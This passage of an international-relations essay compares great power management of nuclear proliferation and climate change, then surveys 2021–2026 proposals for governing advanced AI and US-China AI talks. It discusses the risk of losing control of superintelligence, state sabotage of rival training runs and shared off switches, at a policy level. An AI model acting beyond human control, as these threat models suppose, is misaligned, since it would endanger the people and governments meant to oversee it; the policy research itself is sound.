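Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and keep accounts of it. The agency's inspectors compare the accounts with what they count and measure, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They aim to detect promptly the loss of a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

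The method is much weaker against material that a government has never declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and was inspected regularly, but the IAEA discovered the scale of Iraq's secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites at short notice. The protocol applies only in countries that have accepted it.

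Inspection also does not stop a country that stays outside the treaty from buying what it needs. Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, argues that nuclear suppliers naturally compete to sell technology that makes a bomb easier to build, and that the free market of the 1950s played a key role in India's programme. The device India tested in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

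The United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters responded to India's nuclear test by meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally sold reactors and other sensitive equipment only to non-nuclear states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Buyers had no vote on these rules. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the inspection requirement.

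The United States also put direct pressure on its friends. Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries it coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes. South Korea planned in the mid-1970s to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but cancelled the purchase after Washington warned that it would put the whole security relationship at risk. With Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, Washington settled for secrecy, and the same article credits American policy with deals that kept their arsenals hidden.

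### From five nuclear states to nine

Five countries had tested nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Nine countries have them now, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which were not among the original five. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to develop nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive counts five that later did, including South Africa, although Israel probably had a usable device a year before the treaty opened for signature.

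The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, since a country with an incentive to build a bomb may still decide that it costs too much. The political scientist Etel Solingen puts more weight on domestic politics, particularly what leaders needed to do to stay in power. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that widespread restraint was possible only because the superpowers colluded to coerce some states, and that the superpowers could manage this only because most others complied voluntarily. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, based partly on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

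Accounts differ on why the collusion began. Coe and Vaynman stress the trouble that French and Chinese weapons caused within each alliance. In a review for the International Security Studies Forum, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet concern about West Germany and to Moscow's growing parity with Washington. Either way, the superpowers cooperated because they feared the same outcome, even though they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War.

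North Korea used a gap in the treaty that had been obvious before the signing, when a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it announced its exit on 10 January 2003, it claimed that only one day of that period remained. A month later the IAEA's board declared it in "further non-compliance" and reported to the Security Council that the agency could no longer verify its nuclear material, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts. The world knew about the breach more than three years before North Korea's first test in October 2006, but no great power was willing to take the steps needed to stop it.

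### "Nuclear apartheid" and the prohibition treaty

In 1998, a few months after India tested five more devices, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister and soon afterwards foreign minister, argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divided the world permanently into nuclear haves and have-nots. The members had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, which in his view made the five powers' arsenals legitimate for good. He asked why deterrence should not work for India if it kept the West safe.

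The charge of double standards is hard to answer, but India's motives were mixed from the start. In December 1967 Canada warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that its parliament would probably review aid to India if she refused to sign. She replied that with China at her back and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines" she had to keep open the option of building a bomb. Her atomic energy chief, Vikram Sarabhai, made a more principled demand the next spring. He wanted the superpowers to freeze their arsenals, and said that either every country or none should be allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. Since 2016, India has been asking to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a select club it used to criticise.

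Countries that had joined the treaty also complained about Article VI. The 1980 review conference ended without a final declaration, mainly because of disagreement over that article, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. The nuclear powers can reply that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race among the United States, Russia and China.

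Many non-nuclear states, frustrated by slow progress on disarmament, wrote a treaty of their own. On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with 122 states in favour, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. Members may not possess nuclear weapons, threaten to use them or allow others to station them on their territory. Ireland and Mexico, which had done much to shape the treaty of 1968, were among the main sponsors. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference and none has joined the treaty. The great powers could not prevent it from coming into force in 2021, but its supporters cannot make them follow it. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) counts 101 states behind the treaty.

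Defenders of the older treaty reply that non-nuclear states gained security too. Johnson (1967), presenting the draft in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said that it "must add to the security of all". For most countries the most likely nuclear danger was a neighbour's bomb, and Pakistan's and Argentina's behaviour in 1968 shows how closely governments watched their neighbours. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the regime voluntary national self-restriction, which countries keep to because they feel safer with it. It adds that they feel safe largely because American power polices the wider order, so the benefit depends on how the United States behaves.

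The argument explains why states joined and stayed, including nearly all of the 122 that voted for the ban. It does not excuse the five from their own promise, and it works less well for a country whose rival already has the bomb or one that has reason to fear the managers themselves. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the members failed to agree at a third review conference in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

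### Copenhagen, December 2009

Climate diplomacy began with a different division of duties. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned this into emission targets for industrialised countries only, including Luxembourg but not China. The US Senate objected to any treaty that left out the large developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

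Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The European Union and some developing countries wanted binding emissions targets, and the talks were close to collapse when President Barack Obama met the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa on the last evening. They agreed on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, under which each country would write down its own pledge. In the LSE's *What is the role of great powers in the international politics* (2022), Robert Falkner, a professor at the school, says the deal saved the conference from total collapse but caused great anger because a few governments had made it secretly on the sidelines.

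The full conference could adopt the text only by consensus. In an all-night session, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected, some to the content and some to the way the five had produced it. Tuvalu's delegate compared the promised climate aid to thirty pieces of silver. The conference then "took note" of the Accord, which gave it no formal standing. About 140 countries still wrote in later to support it, and at Cancún a year later the members adopted most of its content over Bolivia's objection.

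The five leaders were powerful enough to block anything stronger. Falkner calls this negative environmental power, meaning that a country that can do great damage to the environment has, in effect, a veto over the talks. The European Union, by contrast, has less to offer in exchange for concessions as it cuts its own pollution.

### The announcement of November 2014

The United States and China chose a different method before the next major conference. After months of private talks, Obama and President Xi Jinping jointly announced national targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States intended to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and would try to reach the peak earlier. It also aimed to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

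The United States and China set targets only for themselves and published them more than a year before the Paris conference, so other governments had time to respond with their own. China also accepted a limit on its total emissions for the first time, which weakened the main American argument against a deal. The two governments added "in light of different national circumstances" to the old formula of differentiated responsibilities, and the Paris Agreement of December 2015 uses nearly the same words.

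Falkner says cooperation between the United States and China enabled the adoption of the Paris Agreement. That cooperation was probably necessary, but it was not enough. More than 180 countries had submitted pledges by the time the Paris conference opened, and small island states successfully pressed for the agreement to mention a limit of 1.5 degrees. The agreement kept the Copenhagen Accord's core idea that each country sets its own target, but this time every country had a part in the text.

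The United States missed its target. Its emissions in 2024 were about a fifth below the 2005 level, and they rose in 2025. China had nearly reached its original energy target by 2024, six years early, and had already raised the target to 25 per cent. Its carbon dioxide emissions had almost stopped growing by then, although they were about a fifth higher than in 2014. China's target to stop emissions growing was easier to meet than the American target to cut them, so these results do not show that China made the greater effort.

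Joint management of climate change was also fragile. President Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The country left in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. China suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The Soviet Union, by contrast, did not break off its work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the Vietnam War.

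### Extending the theory

These cases led English School scholars to ask whether great power management could extend beyond war and peace. In a 2016 article, Cui and Buzan add climate change to its functions and argue that its sources of legitimacy have changed along with the distribution of power and prevailing ideas. In their account, great powers can earn acceptance in this century by dealing with shared threats, whereas Bull's great powers earned it mainly by avoiding war.

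Cui and Buzan took the argument further in *Securitization and the Merger of Great Power Management and Global Governance* (2019), a study of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Once governments treated the epidemic as a security threat, great powers sent money, medical teams and soldiers, international organisations coordinated the work, and charities supplied knowledge and staff. Cui and Buzan offer this response as a model for other shared dangers. The case is encouraging, but cooperation was easy because no great power had to give up anything it valued and none gained from the spread of Ebola.

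In *Special Responsibilities* (2012), which examines nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance, Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors argue that governments assign special responsibilities when neither equal treatment nor raw power is a workable way to divide up a problem. Other states must recognise these responsibilities, which remain open to dispute. A powerful state that accepts one gains legitimacy but also gives others a standard by which to criticise it. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked this way since 1968, and non-nuclear states cite it at every review conference. On climate, the United States disputed the standard itself because it gave China lighter duties.

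In *Great powers, climate change, and global environmental responsibilities*, Falkner and Buzan (2022) ask why no lasting great power management of the climate has emerged. The book's final chapter, *Great powers, climate change and global responsibilities* (2022), gives two reasons. The great powers disagree profoundly about what each of them owes, and it is difficult to match special responsibilities with privileges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons and gave them a recognised status, whereas a country that cuts its emissions faster than others gets no extra vote. Falkner calls today's climate powers "great irresponsibles", a phrase he takes from Bull.

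The same chapter suggests that the great powers might take on a larger role if they came to see climate change as a security threat. Buzan (2026), in *We Will Need to Be Lucky*, expects the emerging world order to be badly under-managed, because each centre of power will look after itself. The most likely remedy he sees is some form of concert on shared problems, which may come only after the climate has become much worse. He thinks climate change calls for cooperation, while AI, biotechnology and access to space encourage competition.

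### What separates the cases

The superpowers could impose much of the nuclear outcome because they controlled reactors, fuel and military protection that other countries needed. Threats to withhold these worked on South Korea and Taiwan, but worked badly on India, which depended on no superpower for its defence, and on North Korea, which had little left to lose. The major powers in climate negotiations had no similar leverage. Five leaders at Copenhagen could prevent a binding treaty but could not make Tuvalu accept their accord. The United States and China could promise only to limit their own emissions, but this still mattered a good deal because they produced about two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

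Cheating on the nuclear treaty was easier to detect than critics sometimes suggest. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, nuclear tests shake the ground, and in 1992 inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Iraq showed that detection could still fail. Emissions are easy to estimate from sales of coal, oil and gas, although the estimates depend on honest statistics. In 2015 China revised its figures to show that it had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported. But a country that misses its Paris target has not broken the agreement, which obliges it to set a target and report on its progress. For emissions, then, p is high and F is close to zero in the notation used above.

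About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than almost any other arms control agreement, though many took decades to do so. France and China, two of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. The Copenhagen Accord was not a treaty, so states could not ratify it. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of emissions. It came into force within a year of its adoption, two months after Obama and Xi joined it on the same day in Hangzhou. Obama joined without asking the Senate, so his successor could leave without asking it either.

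## Proposals for great powers to manage advanced AI, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, Harald Müller of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt and colleagues proposed a concert of powers for the twenty-first century. They worried that the shift of power away from the West could bring back war between great powers, and wanted the strongest states to consult regularly to prevent it. Proposals aimed at advanced AI came about a decade later, and most relied on threats or a binding treaty instead of consultation.

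### A concert of six

In a March 2021 commentary for Project Syndicate, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and the political scientist Charles Kupchan proposed a new concert of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Together, these members account for roughly 70 per cent of world economic output and military spending. Each would keep a senior representative at a permanent headquarters, and leaders would hold regular and emergency summits. Four regional organisations, including the African Union and the Arab League, would have delegations at the headquarters and join meetings about their own regions.

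The six would consult and persuade, but leave the United Nations and other bodies to make and carry out decisions. The group would have no formal procedures or codified rules, and a member could still act alone if it thought its vital interests were at stake. Haass and Kupchan conceded that this design sacrifices representation for effectiveness and reinforces hierarchy. They thought the likely alternative, a world that nobody manages, would be worse for everyone.

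The proposal suits border disputes better than AI. Only two of the six powers, the United States and China, lead in building the most capable systems. A government that expects AI to decide its military future will also see almost any limit on AI as a matter of vital interest, and could use the exception for vital interests to ignore the concert. The six powers also have not been through the kind of ruinous common war that Jervis thought a concert needs.

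### The English School on AI

Writers who explicitly apply the English School to AI have concentrated on subjects other than great power management. Ndzendze and Marwala (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, use Bull's distinction between a system and a society of states to explain why AI spreads unevenly. In their account, states cooperate on AI with those they regard as like themselves and exclude the rest. "AI communities" have therefore begun to form around the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other, with many states in between. They add that the English School has not yet adequately accounted for technology companies, which can play governments off against one another.

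Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Society*, apply the three traditions of international thought that Martin Wight, an older colleague of Bull's, identified. They use the realist tradition to explain the US-Chinese rivalry over military AI and the rationalist tradition, which stresses law and institutions, to explain the European Union's AI Act. They link the revolutionist tradition, which puts humanity before states, to appeals to universal AI ethics. They mention great power management as one of the institutions that sustain order.

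The detailed plans for managing AI come from AI researchers and security specialists, who start from nuclear strategy and arms control. Matching those plans to Bull's functions is therefore an interpretation, but it helps show what each plan would require of the great powers.

### Keeping a balance by sabotage

Bull wanted great powers to preserve the general balance so that none could dictate to the rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage already has this effect in AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

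*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such a system might be able to overpower its rivals. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project before it is complete. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, no government should attempt one.

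The threat escalates in steps. Spies find out what a rival is building, perhaps by breaking into engineers' phones or office messages. Hackers or insiders may then quietly sabotage a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the finished system performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim may not realise what happened. Next would come an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They also consider defence impractical. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

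Governments would have to maintain the balance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that no state will fortify its data centres. Governments would also tell each other in advance which steps they might take, put large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The standoff is meant to be temporary. While it lasts, a state that wants to build more capable AI can reduce the risk of sabotage by letting others check its work.

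Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because governments would not trust a treaty they could not verify. They also reject an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China could watch its site by satellite and would have strong reason to attack it before the programme succeeded.

One weakness in comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while under MAIM a government has to act against an unfinished project based on a guess about where it will lead. The 1973 US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War failed partly because the two sides could not agree on when a dangerous situation had begun, and rival governments would have the same trouble with a training run.

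Sabotage also has to remain possible. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and both as low under a coordinated international halt. The ratings come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, but the point about security does not depend on supporting one.

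In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if AI makes leading projects very hard to hack or infiltrate, states would have only missile attacks left to threaten, which they describe as dangerously unstable. Such a threat might not be believable either. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. They think war would become more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, but by then an attack might come too late.

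### A treaty led by two powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty by MIRI researchers, who want the United States and China to agree to stop the race to superintelligence and bring other countries in. The arrangement comes close to a condominium. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its initial members. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but the researchers want it to stay small so that only a few governments have to approve changes. Other countries could join the treaty without joining the council.

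The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Companies had already passed the upper limit by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. Owners would also have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

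A limit on computing would not be enough on its own, because better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in two years would match one that uses nine times as many calculations today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

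Their case for worldwide membership rests on how quickly others could catch up. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in only about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure. It would cut off chips to those that stayed out, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt dangerous projects by force if necessary. The coalition would thus use sabotage only as a last resort, to enforce a published rule.

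The draft demands more of its managers than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, whereas the United States and China would have to stop their own largest training runs. But the restrictions have no fixed end. They would last until researchers had built a record, over years, of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, which could take decades. Other countries would have little say in deciding when that condition had been met.

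Scher and his co-authors concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of fewer than a dozen people. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Rendall and his co-authors warn that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which no council could monitor.

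### Off switches in several hands

Plans for multi-sovereign deterrence fall between mutual sabotage and joint rule by two powers. In one version, an international organisation would gather most of the world's leading AI chips into a few secure facilities and develop AI there within agreed limits. The organisation and each member state could monitor the work and halt it, using means that range from collective off switches to intervention by a single state in an extreme case. The organisation would stop any member that tried to break away, and the members could stop the organisation if its leaders tried to seize power. Hendrycks and colleagues take a step in this direction by proposing joint off switches to stabilise MAIM.

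Supporters of such plans argue that a balance in AI capability is not enough. Two states with equally good AI would still race to hand their factories and armies over to it, and each could hide what its systems were doing. Supporters also think France, Britain or the European Union could begin without the superpowers by forming an open coalition and announcing which developments would make them intervene.

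Bull expected great powers to bring secondary powers into their arrangements, but under this proposal secondary powers would set up the arrangement themselves. They would have to get the United States and China to hand over most of their best chips, a larger concession than MIRI's treaty would require. Each additional government with an off switch could also use it by mistake or to extract a concession, much as any member of the League of Nations Council could hold up a decision.

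### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is not the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma that supporters of racing often assume. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They were responding to proposals for an American superintelligence programme, including one that a US congressional commission had made the month before.

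One argument against racing to build superintelligence starts from the racers' own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. A rival will therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack. If the project continues, its builders may lose control of a system that by assumption can defeat the strongest armies. They would also have little time for safety work, because an advantage that no rival could match would have to come from extremely rapid progress. If they keep control, the few people in charge will have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, which would endanger the democracy that an American project was meant to defend.

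Katzke and Futerman put these dangers into a table of payoffs. Here the American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two unequal pairs in the published table fit the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read this way, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing if China holds back. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each side therefore does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both sides holding back or both racing, and both sides prefer the first.

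The two games differ in whether a state prefers winning alone to having no race. An invented example shows how the dangers of racing can change that preference. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, a safe victory 15, and war, loss of control or dictatorship 0. If a state that races alone has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, it has about a 61 per cent chance of avoiding all of them. Racing alone is then worth about 9.2, so the state prefers mutual restraint. If the chance is 90 per cent for each danger, racing alone is worth about 10.9, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

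### How much assurance is enough

In a trust dilemma a government needs enough confidence that its rival will hold back. Let q be the probability it gives to this. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so it should hold back whenever

q ≥ 1/9

or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

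In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build its own, which it considers as bad as extinction. It races because 10 per cent is less than 20. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90 per cent sure that China would do the same.

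The two thresholds differ because the table and the example assume different payoffs for a state that races. In the table it gets at most 2 out of 10, but in the example it has a 90 per cent chance of coming through unharmed. The amount of verification a treaty needs therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is, and even experts disagree widely about this.

The two governments also have to agree on the risks and rewards of racing. If Beijing fears losing control of AI but an American president thinks control is easy and winning is valuable, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing, if it understands this, will race too. To prevent this, leaders would have to change their view of the danger. Better inspections would not help, because Washington would not be racing out of distrust.

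Katzke and Futerman assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, because they aim to show that the case for racing defeats itself. The American political scientist James Fearon doubts this assumption. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, governments have less reason to race or to attack a rival's project, but ordinary competition over military AI would continue. Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control to succeed for military AI, because military and civilian uses of general AI are almost impossible to tell apart. They think a ban on superintelligence could work because such a project would be distinct from most civilian AI and not yet part of the economy.

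### The case for a lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to develop advanced AI because the technology is dangerous. In his view, a comfortable lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment to spend extra time on safety, which it could not do in a close race. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Even someone very worried about loss of control might accept this argument if they thought the alternative was a close race.

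Rendall and his co-authors reply that the United States might not win, that China might attack before it won, and that a domestic dictator could exploit an American monopoly. A lead also improves safety only if the leading government uses it for that purpose, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Katzke and Futerman add that the lead disappears if China can steal the research, and that China has more reason to use force if it cannot, a problem that better planning cannot remove.

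The triple risk in the title of the October 2026 article is being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks. Matthew Rendall and his co-authors suggest that Washington may be misjudging China. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip exports. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American-linked sources. Technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation, have done much of the lobbying.

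In a trust dilemma, such a mistake could be disastrous, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will start the race itself. But the evidence about China comes mostly from its public conduct, which would not reveal a secret programme. Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge this limit and that China may yet feel compelled to race.

Some proposals recommend that governments share research on AI safety even without a treaty. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to pass on a solution, as American officials did when they hinted to Moscow about coded locks for nuclear weapons. Sharing research would require less of the great powers than a treaty and might go ahead even if negotiations failed. But a method for controlling an advanced AI system may be harder to separate from the system itself than a coded lock was from a warhead.

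### Waiting for a crisis

Researchers at Chatham House, the London policy institute, doubt that governments will accept any serious limit on AI before something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the obstacles are national interests and the absence of enforcement, rather than a lack of foresight. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Middle powers fear losing access to the technology, and international organisations have no means of enforcement.

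A crisis could change these calculations because it makes inaction damaging and weakens those who normally block agreement. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. The global WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. The response to COVID-19 was much less coordinated. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments do best in a crisis when they can build on existing institutions and expertise, and that crises produce rules far more reliably than they produce good rules.

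The argument resembles Jervis's, with a smaller disaster in place of a great war, and likewise implies that the powers must suffer first. People could still write rules after Chernobyl and the banking collapse, but they might not have that chance after losing control of a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also warn that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to police its use as well as new training, which would require far more intrusive controls.

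Governments might draw the wrong lesson from a smaller crisis. They would probably respond to an AI-driven market crash with new rules for banks, not limits on AI training. If the cause were unclear, the great powers might blame each other and race harder. The Cuban missile crisis is a more hopeful precedent, because the superpowers agreed on a hotline within eight months even though they had avoided war. They had an idea to work from, since Americans outside government had been suggesting a direct link for several years.

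Wilkinson and her co-authors want governments to have proposals for AI ready, including draft treaties they could adopt quickly and agreed lists of unacceptable risks. They propose giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, setting up back channels between rival governments' experts, and preparing technical means of shutting models down. They also ask AI companies to share more information with governments, since the companies hold most of the evidence about what has failed.

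## What the great powers have agreed on AI, 2023 to December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about AI incidents, one of the preparations that Wilkinson and her co-authors wanted. The two countries had held official talks on AI, with long gaps, since 2023. They have signed no AI treaty, and neither has promised the other to limit what its companies build.

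### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States and China both endorsed a non-binding call for the responsible military use of AI. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, a broader text on the risks of AI. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They promised to work together to understand the danger, but did not agree to any limits.

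Two weeks later President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, and they agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed a channel for AI emergencies. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Chinese officials also complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

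The timing did not help, because the Americans faced an election within six months and could not promise that the next president would keep any agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame the make-up of the delegations and want future ones to pair senior officials with technical experts.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this first round of diplomacy modest. The clearest result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a similar passage in a document on military AI.

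Neither government gave up much by making the Lima promise, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. But both governments published the promise, and it remains their clearest shared commitment on military AI.

### Trump and Xi, 2025 to May 2026

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States became publicly more reluctant than China to join AI agreements. At the Paris AI summit that February, China signed the closing statement while the United States and Britain refused. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, mainly to discuss trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. In February 2026, 35 of the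 85 governments at a conference on military AI in Spain endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China were not among them.

AI became a regular subject for the American and Chinese leaders when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced the agreement. Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed it only informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

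MacCarthy and Schonander urged the two governments that July to keep the dialogue modest. Under their proposal, officials would share technical practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating anything or discussing export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. Such an exchange would be hard to derail because neither side would be asking for concessions. But it would also exclude China's main grievance, the American limits on chip sales, which would remove one of Beijing's stronger reasons to take part.

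### The Washington texts

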